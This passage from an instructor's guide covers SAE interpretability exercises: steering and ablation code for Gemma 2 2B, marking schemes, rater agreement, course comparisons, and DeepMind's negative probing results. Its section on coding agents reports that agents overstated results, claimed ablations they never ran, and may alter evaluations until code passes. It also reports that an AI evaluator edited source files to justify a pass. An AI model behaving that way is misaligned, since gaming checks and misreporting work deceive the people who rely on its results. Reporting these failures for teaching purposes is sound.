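    return cache[hook][0, 1:].mean(dim=0)

v_latent = unit(sae.W_dec[i])
v_random = unit(torch.randn_like(v_latent))
v_means = unit(sum(mean_act(a) - mean_act(b) for a, b in pairs))

def push(v, size):
    def edit(x, hook):
        start = 0 if x.shape[1] == 1 else 1
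        x[:, start:] += size * v
        return x
    return edit

with lm.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(hook, push(v_latent, 40))]):
    print(lm.generate("A banana is", max_new_tokens=40))
```

The line that sets `start` skips the beginning-of-sequence token only when the model reads the prompt. After that, TransformerLens passes the hook one new token at a time, so code that always skipped the first position would steer only the prompt.

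The student sets the steering size by trying 20, 40, 80 and 120 on five spare openings and keeping the value with the best harmonic mean. They do this separately for the latent and the difference-in-means vector, and use the latent's size for both random controls. They draw five random latents with a similar density and use each on two openings. In the plain-prompting condition, they put "The following was written by a comedian." before each opening.

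Ten new openings and six conditions give 60 texts. The student removes the comedian sentence, shuffles the texts and gives them to a partner, who rates each from 0 to 2 without knowing its condition. The student computes the harmonic mean for each text, then averages the results in the last column.

| Condition | Size | Humour | Fit to opening | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
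| No change | 0 | | | | |
| Chosen latent | | | | | |
| Five random latents | | | | | |
| Random direction | | | | | |
| Difference-in-means | | | | | |
| Plain prompting | 0 | | | | |

For the ablation half, the student takes 20 jokes that played no part in choosing the latent and on which it fires before the punchline. This program removes the latent and returns the loss at each position:

```python
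def ablate(i):
    def edit(x, hook):
        f = sae.encode(x)[..., i].detach()
        f[:, 0] = 0
        return x - f[..., None] * sae.W_dec[i]
    return edit

loss = lm.run_with_hooks(joke, return_type="loss", loss_per_token=True,
                         fwd_hooks=[(hook, ablate(i))])
```

The student subtracts the loss without the hook from the loss with it, then averages the difference over the positions from the latent's first firing onwards, since ablation can't affect earlier ones. They repeat this with another latent of similar strength on the same jokes, and with the chosen latent on plain texts where it happens to fire.

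| Latent removed | Rise in loss on jokes | Rise in loss on plain texts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen latent | | |
| Another latent of similar strength | | |

The main outcomes have different readings:

| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| The chosen latent raises humour well above both random controls, and the text stays fluent. | The direction affects how funny the text is at this strength. If the strength exceeds the latent's maximum, the result may not apply to ordinary text. |
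| The chosen latent and the random controls raise humour equally. | The disturbance made the text odd, and the rater found odd text funny. |
| Humour rises but fit or fluency falls to near zero. | The push is too strong, or the latent promotes words about jokes without producing any. Reading the texts will usually show which. |
| Difference-in-means works and the latent doesn't. | The model can be steered towards humour at this layer, but this latent is a poor way to do it. |
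| Plain prompting fails too. | Gemma 2 2B may be too weak a comedian for the experiment, so the student should switch to an easier concept, such as the sea. |
| Steering works, but ablation has no more effect than removing the other latent. | Other directions may carry the same information, or the latent may be too weak in ordinary text to matter. |
| Ablation raises the loss on jokes much more than on plain texts, but steering does nothing. | Gemma uses the latent to predict jokes that have already begun, but adding it doesn't start one. |

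Ten texts per condition are enough to detect only large effects. If scores vary by about 0.8 from text to text, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.36, so a gap smaller than about 0.7 could easily be due to chance. AxBench found a gap of 0.12 between difference-in-means and SAE latents at layer 10 of the 2B model. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 360 texts per condition.

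## Setting and marking an assignment

A pair of students needs about ten hours to apply the checks from the earlier sections to three latents in GPT-2 small, and about twelve hours in Gemma 2 2B. These estimates assume the students have already rebuilt a dashboard, as in ARENA's exercises. The GPT-2 version runs on a laptop. The Gemma version needs a graphics card because the model's weights take up about 5 GB at 16-bit precision. A card with 16 GB of memory has enough room for the weights, the SAE and the activations.

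### The assignment

The instructor gives each pair a tested notebook, a concept such as humour, and a random seed. The pair then works through these steps:

1. Load the SAE, run the three checks against the published values, and record its identifying details.
2. Draw 30 latents with the seed. Then search for the concept by any method, log every dashboard opened, and choose one latent.
3. Rate the 30 random latents separately, without labels. Each student reads snippets from every activation band, writes an explanation if there is one, and only then marks the latent as interpretable or not.
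4. Write a hypothesis for the chosen latent and for the first two random ones, with the results that would refute it. Send all three to the instructor before opening any label.
5. Reveal the labels and run new sentences, half of which fit the hypothesis and half of which are near misses.
6. Predict what each latent makes the model write, then steer and ablate with controls.
7. Report every latent drawn, opened or dropped.

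| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | What it shows the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load and check | 1 h | 1.5 h | whether the later results come from a working SAE |
| 2. Draw and search | 1 h | 1 h | how many latents the pair passed over |
| 3. Rate 30 latents | 1.5 h | 1.5 h | whether the two students apply the same standard |
| 4. Write hypotheses | 1.5 h | 1.5 h | whether they can turn examples into a claim that could fail |
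| 5. Test on new sentences | 2 h | 2 h | whether they looked for counterexamples |
| 6. Intervene | 1.5 h | 3 h | whether they can tell the latent's effect from that of any push |
| 7. Report | 1.5 h | 1.5 h | whether the conclusions match the results |

Some of the 30 latents will fire too rarely to judge. The pair should list any that fire fewer than 20 times in the sample and draw replacements from the same seed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* left such latents out of its percentages, which makes an SAE look more interpretable. If a pair finds 19 of 30 latents interpretable after replacing six rare ones, that is 63% of the latents they rated but 53% of the 36 they drew.

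Step 4 uses the first two random latents because a pair of students free to choose would pick the clearest. Latents selected for their effect on the model's answers, without regard to clarity, can also get higher ratings than random ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that crowdworkers rated the interpretability of random latents at 52.8 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the 30 latents that most affected a grammar task and 81.5 for the 30 that most affected a task on people's biographies. A marker should therefore expect a latent from the concept search to look better than a random one, and should give no credit for the difference.

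For step 5, the pair can use the threshold from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*: the latent must fire on at least 80% of the sentences that fit the hypothesis and on at most 20% of the near misses. This threshold is a convention, and results can depend heavily on it. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 90%, the share of their interpretations that passed all their tests fell from 80% to about 50%. The pair therefore has to set the threshold before running anything.

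Step 6 requires a separate prediction because a latent often promotes something other than what it responds to. Liu and colleagues examined 215 Gemma Scope latents whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests, and found that the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. Latent 14,100 in the 16,384-latent SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. A layer 0 latent responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no evident connection. A student who correctly identifies what the tourism latent responds to may still be wrong to predict that it will make Gemma write "tourism".

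GPT-2 small writes too poorly for anyone to judge its jokes, so students using it measure probabilities in step 6. Before looking at the logit effects, they list ten single-token words that the latent should make more likely. They then steer on 20 neutral openings, record the average change in the log probability of those words, and repeat the measurement with five random latents. The Gemma version uses the 60 blind-rated texts from the previous section, which account for most of the extra time it takes.

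### A weak and a strong answer

**Both answers below are invented examples**, as is the latent they describe. The latent comes from the blind-labelling exercise and has the label "humor and jokes", but it fires on the word "joke" and not on actual jokes.

| Part of the answer | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | We searched Neuronpedia for "humor". | We searched for "humor", "joke" and "pun" and opened 14 dashboards, all listed in the appendix. This one had the clearest examples. |
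| Reading | This is the humour feature. | Before seeing the label, we wrote: "the word 'joke' in any sense". |
| Examples | The top five examples are all about jokes. | The reading fits 12 of 12 snippets in the strongest band and 5 of 12 in the weakest. |
| Label | Neuronpedia agrees with us. | The label predicts firing on jokes. The latent was silent on both jokes we tried. |
| New sentences | None. | Our reading failed on "hilarious" and on a file name. We changed it to "words that call something funny or a joke". In 20 new sentences, the latent fired on 9 of 10 that fit and 1 of 10 near misses. |
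| Steering | With the feature turned up, the answer about bananas was funny. | Humour averaged 0.5 out of 2 with this latent, 0.4 with five random latents and 1.3 with a comedian prompt. Ten texts per condition can't separate the first two. |
| Conclusion | Gemma has a humour feature that controls its jokes. | The latent responds to talk about jokes. We found no sign that it makes text funnier, but we could have missed a small effect. |

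Several lines of the weak answer may be true, since the top five examples probably do mention jokes and one steered output may have been funny. A marker who checks the answer against the dashboard will find nothing wrong until the conclusion. The strong answer deserves the higher mark because it reports that the student's first interpretation failed, that the chosen latent has a misleading label, and that steering had no clear effect.

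### Agreement between two raters

Step 3 produces two independent sets of ratings. Suppose they come out like this:

| | Student B: interpretable | Student B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A: interpretable | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Student A: not | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 30 |

The students agree on 22 of 30 latents, or 73%. But each of them says "interpretable" 19 times out of 30, so they would often agree even if they rated at random in those proportions. By chance, both would say yes on 19 × 19 / 30 = 12.0 latents and both no on 11 × 11 / 30 = 4.0, for 16.1 agreements, or 54%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could:

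$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.733 - 0.536}{1 - 0.536} \approx 0.43.$$

The students' agreement is 43% of the way from chance to perfect, which falls in the band that *ALICE* (2024) lists as moderate (0.41 to 0.60). With only 30 latents, though, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the same pair's agreement could be anywhere from "slight" to "substantial" on another sample of latents.

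The same 73% agreement can come with a much lower kappa. If both students had said yes on 22 latents, and each had been the only one to say yes on four of the other eight, chance agreement would be 77% and kappa would be −0.15. Agreement within one point on a rating scale has the same weakness. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a neural network and came within one point of each other 78% of the time, yet the average kappa was −0.02. The paper attributes this to raters with different expertise using the scale differently.

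Kappa can also be higher when raw agreement is lower. Two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues sorted 40 latents into three categories by how their input and output meanings were related. They agreed on 70%, slightly less than the two students did, but their kappa was higher, at 0.576, because with three categories they had only about a 29% chance of agreeing by luck.

Each student in the example called 63% of the 30 latents interpretable, but they both said yes to only 15 (50%), and at least one said yes to 23 (77%). A report on the readability of an SAE should give that range. The students should also keep their original ratings after discussing the eight they disagreed on. The two raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* inspected 30 latents together, so their result doesn't show how often they would have disagreed.

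If students write their explanations before answering, as raters did in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the marker can see whether two students said yes for the same reason. If one wrote "legal terms" and the other "the word 'the'", kappa still counts their answers as agreement, even though they disagree about what the feature represents. That study also allowed "maybe" as an answer, as did *Jumping Ahead* (2024), whose five raters saw examples from the full range of activations. In a class, "maybe" makes it easy for students to avoid deciding, so offering only "yes" and "no" is better for a first assignment.

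Kappa shouldn't affect the mark directly. If students knew that it did, they would confer, and a pair in which one copied the other would score highest. The marks should go to the students' account of their disagreements.

### A marking scheme

| What the marker looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| The report identifies the SAE and latents fully, and the checks match the published values or the pair explains the gap | 10 |
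| The log includes every latent drawn, opened or dropped | 15 |
| Each hypothesis fits the snippets, predates the label and names a result that would refute it | 20 |
| New sentences test for both wrong firing and silence, and the report gives every result | 20 |
| The interventions have controls, and a null result comes with a method that did work | 15 |
| The pair gives its first ratings and kappa, and explains the disagreements | 5 |
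| The conclusions claim no more than the results support | 15 |

No points depend on whether a latent was interpretable or whether steering worked. A pair whose hypothesis fails on seven of ten sentences can still earn full marks.

If only confirmed hypotheses earned credit, students would be rewarded for searching for a hypothesis that passes instead of testing one. A wrong reading that predicts correctly about half the time will still get at least eight sentences out of ten right about 5% of the time. A student who tries 20 such readings on 20 latents has about a two-in-three chance of at least one pass, and can submit it as a finding without the report looking dishonest. Requiring a complete log and an early hypothesis makes this harder to hide, and giving equal credit for a refutation removes the incentive.

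Under equal credit, a student could write an absurd hypothesis, refute it in five minutes and ask for full marks. The third line of the scheme therefore requires the hypothesis to fit the snippets the student had already read. A vague hypothesis such as "related to communication" also loses points there, because no sentence could refute it. A null steering result counts only if the same setup could have detected an effect, which a clear result from the difference-in-means vector would show.

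Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, uses similar criteria to choose people for a research training programme. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says that in his ideal application, the applicant identifies a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes it up clearly. He also lists scepticism and truth-seeking among the qualities he values.

Northeastern University tells students whose steering works badly to try another concept from their list, because a concept that responds well will make the rest of the semester more productive. That is sensible for a long project, but if six teams each keep the one concept out of three that worked, the class will see six successes and overestimate how often steering succeeds. A line in each report on the dropped concepts would prevent this.

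### What is left to assess when an agent can do the notebook

A coding agent can already do much of this assignment. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a working set of scripts for testing Gemma Scope latents and let it revise each interpretation for up to ten rounds. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no spending limit, it passed every test for 19 of 25 latents, with an average of 13.3 million tokens each. On a restricted budget, it passed every test for 2 of 25. Having up to ten rounds made the tests easier to pass, since the agent stopped at its first success, and a language model judged some of them. Still, an instructor should assume that a student with an agent and enough time can hand in a complete notebook with plausible results.

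Callum McDougall announced new ARENA exercises in February 2026. Earlier versions of ARENA advised students to work without coding assistants, but he now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues for keeping the exercises because they provide four things that a coding agent and a paper don't: tested notebooks, a structure that guides the student through the topic, an explanation of how the work fits into the field, and exercises about how such work fails. In one of these, students are given a failed steering experiment and have to explain the failure mechanistically. McDougall worries that agents write decent first drafts of code and evaluations but may, on later iterations, alter an evaluation until the code passes.

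Good evidence supports the first and last of these points. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, often caused by missing packages, model loading or mismatched array shapes, so a tested notebook saves students time. They also found that agents overstated their results. One agent, replicating the indirect object identification circuit, concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples; the full dataset gave 0.72. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same project, mentions agents that claimed to have run ablation studies that were not in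 their code.

A marker who reads only the report will miss such errors. Bai and colleagues built an AI evaluator that agreed with human experts on over 80% of checklist items when it could run the code, but on only about 45% when it could not. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, which would be 33 hours for a class of 15 pairs. To save time, the marker can instead pick one number from each report at random and rerun the cell that produced it. The evaluator could do some of the remaining checks, since it usually finished an agent's project in under half an hour and raised 51 problems that the experts had missed. But it missed 20 that they caught, and in early runs it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so it should be given a read-only copy.

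Code is no longer good evidence of what a student understands, so the scheme above gives no points for writing it. Students can just as easily have an agent interpret the latents, so a supervised session has to test that skill. The instructor draws a new random latent, prints its snippets without the label, and gives each student half an hour to write a hypothesis and ten test sentences by hand. The class then tests the sentences together. The 20 points for hypotheses can depend partly on this session, since a student who has practised on three latents should be able to handle a fourth.

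A second supervised task can follow McDougall's idea of an exercise built around failure. The instructor hands out a notebook with a planted fault, such as a steering strength far below the latent's natural activation or a hook point one layer off. An agent could diagnose either fault, so students have to explain the result aloud, in the room. They can use agents freely for everything else.

### Stanford's alternative

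Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* sets a project worth 75% of the grade. Groups of two or three implement a published paper and write a walk-through of the motivation, methods and analysis behind one key figure. A doctoral student or industry researcher mentors each group. Groups hand in either a notebook or a repository with a one-page report. Stanford marks the project for completion, meaning whether the group reproduced the figure, and focuses on whether another student could follow the explanation.

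This format suits a course that covers many methods. Every group has a fixed target, the marker can compare the result with the published figure, and the focus on readability rewards clear explanation more than the amount of code. Stanford notes that most interpretability papers already have a public repository, so it doesn't ask groups to replicate a whole paper.

Reproducing a published figure gives students less practice in doubting a result, because the figure was chosen for having worked and the group never has to decide whether a latent deserves its name. If the figure fails to reproduce, the project looks like a failure. An AI agent may also know the answer in advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published analyses of how models perform particular tasks. The agent did well, but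 it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. The published answer may also be wrong. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

An SAE course can combine the two formats by asking students to reproduce a published figure and then repeat it for a random sample of latents. A group might use a similar latent in Gemma Scope to rebuild the chart from *Towards Monosemanticity* that shows how much of the Arabic latent's activity falls on Arabic script. It would then make the same chart for ten latents drawn with the instructor's seed. For most of the ten, the group will first have to find a rule that recognises the latent's concept, and for some it won't find one.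 Nobody has published those ten charts, so neither the group nor its agent can copy them.

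## What students learn and how much course time it deserves

A ten-to-twelve-hour assignment takes up a large share of a course that covers many methods. In 2026, interpretability courses ranged from having two sets of exercises on SAEs to having no dedicated session on them. Instructors differ on whether an SAE is a research tool, a source of steering vectors or an exercise in statistics.

### Five courses

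ARENA covers SAEs at the greatest length. Its single set of SAE exercises had grown very long, so McDougall divided it in early 2026. Set 1.3.3 covers individual SAEs and includes the dashboard exercise. Set 1.4.2 covers circuits, meaning the ways latents in one layer influence those in later layers. In 1.4.2, students write their own code to build attribution graphs and prune them to a readable size before using an existing library, circuit-tracer. McDougall also added a set on linear probes before 1.3.3 and one after it on *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The course now teaches SAEs as one of several ways to interpret an activation vector.

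Northeastern University's course treats SAE latents mainly as ready-made steering vectors. The humour exercise is in week 2, which covers steering, and students are told that they don't need to understand how SAEs are trained. The schedule devotes week 6 to probes and week 8 to circuits, but no week after the second has SAEs as its titled topic (Northeastern University, 2026).

The course description for Stanford's CS 221M lists SAEs alongside probing, steering and causal abstraction, but no session title includes them. Five of the ten sessions before the guest lectures cover causal methods, in which students change a model's internal state to test a hypothesis about it. Probing and steering get one session each. SAEs may well have come up in the steering session or in a guest lecture, since Neel Nanda was one of the speakers.

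Kris Sankaran, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has students train an SAE instead of loading a pretrained one. In *Sparse Autoencoders* (Sankaran, 2026), the notes for an April lecture, students first use a three-latent SAE to recover two known directions from artificial data. They then run about 2,500 web articles through GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, average the activations over each article, and train a 500-latent SAE on the averages, which takes about 19 seconds. The notes then list the top ten articles for each of the first ten latents.

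Those lists would make a good exam question. The notes suggest that latent 0 is mainly about languages, but all ten of its articles are about religion, and most are about Christianity. The code doesn't fix PyTorch's random seed, so the remark may describe an earlier training run in which latent 0 represented something else. Latents 1, 4 and 8 have identical lists, with articles on inflation, a Bronze Age shipwreck and housing in Ottawa. Most likely all three have zero activation on every article, because sorting a row of zeros returns the same arbitrary order each time. If so, any theme a student found in that list would come from the sort order and not from the latents.

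Fausto Carcassi ran a four-week project course at the University of Amsterdam in the first semester of 2025/26. His plan for students, set out in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, has each group apply an existing library, such as one for SAEs or circuit finding, to the same small model. The groups work independently and compare their discoveries at a fair in the last week. Carcassi wanted a model trained on a small, well-defined world such as mazes, so that the class would know in advance what its weights might contain.

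| Course | Place of SAEs | What students do with them |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA | one set on single SAEs, another on circuits, in a one-week interpretability block | rebuild a dashboard, then trace links between latents |
| Northeastern | part of the steering week | search Neuronpedia and steer with what they find |
| Stanford | in the course description, with no titled session | depends on the project they choose |
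| Wisconsin | one set of lecture notes | train a small SAE and read its top examples |
| Amsterdam | one of several libraries for a group project | apply it to a small model and compare findings with other groups |

### What the exercises offer

SAE exercises need little equipment. No other common exercise lets beginners examine a real model's internals so quickly, except perhaps training a probe, which requires labelled examples first.

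Pretrained SAEs and feature browsers also give students plenty of claims to test. Neuronpedia has millions of automated labels, many of them wrong, and a student can refute one in a minute by typing a sentence. A claim about a circuit might take days to test. A student who finds that a latent labeled "humor" doesn't activate on jokes has practised forming a hypothesis and giving it up, which is useful even if SAEs are a poor research tool.

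Sankaran gives another reason, and this one depends on the tool. He calls methods that start from curated examples of a concept *confirmatory*, because the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. In an audit of a model's fairness or safety, the important concepts may be ones nobody thought to check. He presents SAEs as an *exploratory* method for such cases.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. Detecting whether a text mentions dogs and steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge both start from a named concept. When a researcher asks which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline, the concepts are the output. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often lose to simpler methods when the concept is known, but argue that SAEs are especially good at finding unknown ones. A concept is unknown in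 this sense if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand. Surprise, for example, is a familiar idea, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses that Movva and others published in 2025. It trains an SAE on embeddings of a set of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short word sequences, and raters found them more helpful.

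Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less damage when it is used only to suggest a hypothesis. Once a latent has suggested protest as a concept, the researcher can mark which headlines mention protest and check the hypothesis without the SAE. The check would work even if the latent missed half of those headlines, whereas a classifier or steering vector built on the same latent would inherit its errors.

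That argument suits the classroom well, because students already make the same check when they write new sentences. But neither of the two main successes that Peng and colleagues describe used a released SAE with public dashboards. In the headline study, researchers trained their own SAE on the texts they wanted to study. In the other, Anthropic researchers used a related sparse method on the company's own models to study how a model plans rhymes and adds numbers. Movva, who led the headline study, is also a lead author of the position paper.

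### The negative results

The most influential evidence against SAEs came from a Google DeepMind team that had worked on them extensively. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users, to see how well a detector would work on kinds of prompt it hadn't seen in training.

They trained on 4,046 prompts, mostly harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench and ordinary requests from the instruction dataset Alpaca, and held back 1,014 more for validation. They added *jailbreaks*, texts that try to get around a model's refusals, to some harmful requests. They added instructions to others that made the request harmless, such as asking only for its word count. The 3,850 test prompts came from other collections and had jailbreaks and harmless instructions that did not appear in training.

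The detectors use layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on these activations fits about 3,584 weights, one per dimension, to 4,046 examples, so it can easily pick up accidental differences between the two collections. A detector that uses one SAE latent fits little more than a threshold. Smith and colleagues therefore expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAE to do better on new ones.

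The linear probe scored almost perfectly even on the new prompts, and the best single latent scored lower. Smith and colleagues then let the detector use 2 to 50 latents. They chose these by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts, much as a student ranks latents in a paired search. With five or more latents, the detector was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on new ones, the reverse of what they had predicted.

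They tried to rule out a weak SAE as the cause. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had not been trained on the model's own replies, so the team finetuned them on chat data. Finetuning helped noticeably but didn't close the gap. For a class that studies refusals, this is another reason to use Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token and another on SAE latents for the same token. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with far more examples of one answer than the other, and with some labels wrong, since a short list of meaningful latents ought to help most when the data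 are poor. The SAE classifiers didn't consistently beat the others in any of these conditions. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's commentary, adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAEs for discovery. SAEs at first looked good at revealing poor data and spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answer in one dataset. Peng and colleagues would call these unknown concepts. But simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. Smith and colleagues had a similar experience on a small scale. Latents showed them that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in a bracket, and they removed the differences before training any detector. They thought they could probably have found these differences without an SAE, given more time.

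The DeepMind team announced that it would deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being because of these results, others like them and known faults such as absorption. Smith and colleagues no longer hoped that a little more work on SAEs would make models easy to understand, but they still valued SAEs for exploring puzzling model behaviour and recommended that researchers keep them among their tools.

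Christopher Potts, who estimated the cost of Gemma Scope, wrote in 2026 that he had often talked to junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. This criticism matters to instructors more than benchmark results do. By his account, the field treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from May 2024 until DeepMind's announcement, without the experimental results to justify it. Potts is not a neutral observer, since he helped to create AxBench and works on causal methods that compete with SAEs. But he thinks the sudden swing away from SAEs was as irrational as the earlier enthusiasm, and he would have preferred the field to spread its effort across methods throughout.

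Potts also doubts that SAEs discover concepts without effort from the researcher. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and nobody has shown that it reliably finds the most important concepts in a model. If a concept is missing, a researcher can only change the setup and train again.

### Replies, and what followed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that DeepMind's probing experiment tested whether simple detectors generalise better, and that the negative result counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he said, a detector that used a few of its latents might not generalise better than one that used the whole vector. Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept worth detecting, so a method said to find a model's concepts should at least have come close.

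Marks would rather test cases in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones a detector may use. His example comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. A classifier learns to predict people's professions from their biographies, but it also relies on gender because the training examples link the two. A researcher inspects the latents the classifier depends on and removes those that respond to gender. This method doesn't need examples that break the link between gender and profession, but a linear probe for gender would. Marks accepts that the example is now less convincing, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

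A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the benchmark used human definitions of harm. The model's concept of harm may be slightly different, and a latent that captured the model's concept would score lower on the benchmark while describing the model better. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the linear probe generalised better than several latents together.

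One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks by comparing SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data in ways that are often helpful but not uniquely correct. He wrote that SAEs could still suggest hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that use fewer resources and need no access to a model's internals. Marks largely agreed. He had always treated SAEs as an approximate tool, and thought the results were a bigger setback for people who had hoped for a complete and exact account of a model.

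DeepMind retreated only partially, and it released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. That month, Smith and Nanda co-authored a toolkit that uses SAEs to analyse collections of text, including the differences between models' outputs. Nanda also led a call that month for interpretability researchers to work on narrower, more practical goals instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen showed improved steering results, although prompting still did better.

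After these developments, SAEs have a plausible role in discovery and a weaker one in detection. But the evidence for discovery comes from only a few studies, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods did as well as SAEs on one discovery task. An instructor can fairly present the question as open, and students who have read both sides and tested a few latents are well prepared to discuss it.

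### What the surveys measure

ARENA surveys participants before and after each programme. Its reports cover 29 people from the seventh programme (January and February 2026) and 26 from the eighth (May and June). Both groups rated their own competence out of 10.

| Subject | Seventh programme | Eighth programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 (+3.3) | 3.7 to 6.4 (+2.7) |
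| Identifying circuits | 4.2 to 8.7 (+4.5) | 4.3 to 7.9 (+3.6) |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 (+3.0) | 3.0 to 6.0 (+3.0) |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 to 7.9 (+3.4) | 3.7 to 7.3 (+3.6) |

The report on the eighth programme gives the final interpretability rating as 6.4 in its summary and 6.3 in its account of the week, but the difference is too small to matter.

None of these figures is about SAEs, which were one of nine topics in the seventh programme's interpretability week and one of eleven in the eighth's. The other topics included building a transformer and finding the indirect object identification circuit. A participant could have skipped the SAE exercises and still rated their interpretability skills at 7.

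The gain in interpretability was smaller in the eighth programme, while the gains in the other two subjects held steady or rose. The main change to that week was new material on probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. McDougall estimates that each new set of exercises takes one to two days, so the three add three to six days of work to a five-day week. Several participants found the pace too intense, and some reported that they and others had got only about halfway through. But the cohorts differed, and 26 ratings don't give a precise average. If individual gains have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between the two programmes' average gains has a standard error of about 0.5, so the drop of 0.6 could easily be chance.

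Another weakness of self-ratings in this subject is that a student who has just learned how often dashboards mislead might rate their skill lower, even though their judgement has improved. ARENA asked participants afterwards how accurate their first rating had been, though these answers are also self-reports. After the seventh programme, roughly equal numbers said they had rated themselves too high, too low or about right. In the eighth cohort, most said about right and a sizeable minority said too low.

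Nine of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth programme chose interpretability as their favourite part of the course, more than chose any other subject. One participant asked whether ARENA should teach less of it, given shifting priorities in industry.

Northeastern University invited students in its spring 2026 course to join a study of the course's learning outcomes. The study could improve on self-ratings by testing what students can do, but SAEs are a small part of that course too, so the overall result wouldn't show whether the humour exercise worked.

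Measuring the effect of SAE exercises would take two groups of students with the same total hours. An instructor could randomly assign half the class to the SAE exercises and half to exercises on linear probes, then give everyone the same test. The test should favour neither group. For example, students could read five short claims about a model's internals, some about latents and some about probes, and say what is wrong with each. An experiment that split ARENA's eighth cohort into two groups of 13 could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.1 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 students in each group, or roughly five such cohorts.

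### Where instructors differ

Courses differ on whether students should train an SAE. Sankaran has them write the loss function, while Northeastern University lets them skip training. Training makes some faults easy to understand, since a student who has seen the penalty term knows why latents go silent or absorb one another. But it takes time that students could spend testing latents. An instructor could settle the question for a class by asking students to explain a printout like Sankaran's, with three identical lists. If students who have only browsed dashboards suspect dead latents as often as those who trained an SAE, the instructor can drop the training exercise.

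Instructors could teach with a model whose contents the class already knows, such as Carcassi's maze model. Students could then check their findings, which they can't do with Gemma. But a maze model has no latents for jokes or legal language, and what students learn from it may not carry over to models that do. To compare the two approaches, an instructor could give two groups equal hours, one on each kind of model, and see which group writes better hypotheses for an unfamiliar Gemma latent in a supervised session. An instructor could run a similar comparison without training a model by using SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark in SAELens.

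**Whether SAEs should come before linear probes.** ARENA and Stanford teach probes early, whereas Northeastern University introduces Neuronpedia in week 2 and probes in week 6. Starting with Neuronpedia lets students explore their concept before they have any labelled data, but it risks the habit Potts describes. To check for it at the end of the course, the instructor can hand out 500 labelled tweets and ask for a sarcasm detector that uses a model's activations. Given the results from Kantamneni and colleagues, a student should train a linear probe first, or at least compare an SAE with one. If many students who learned SAEs first go straight to Neuronpedia, the order should change.

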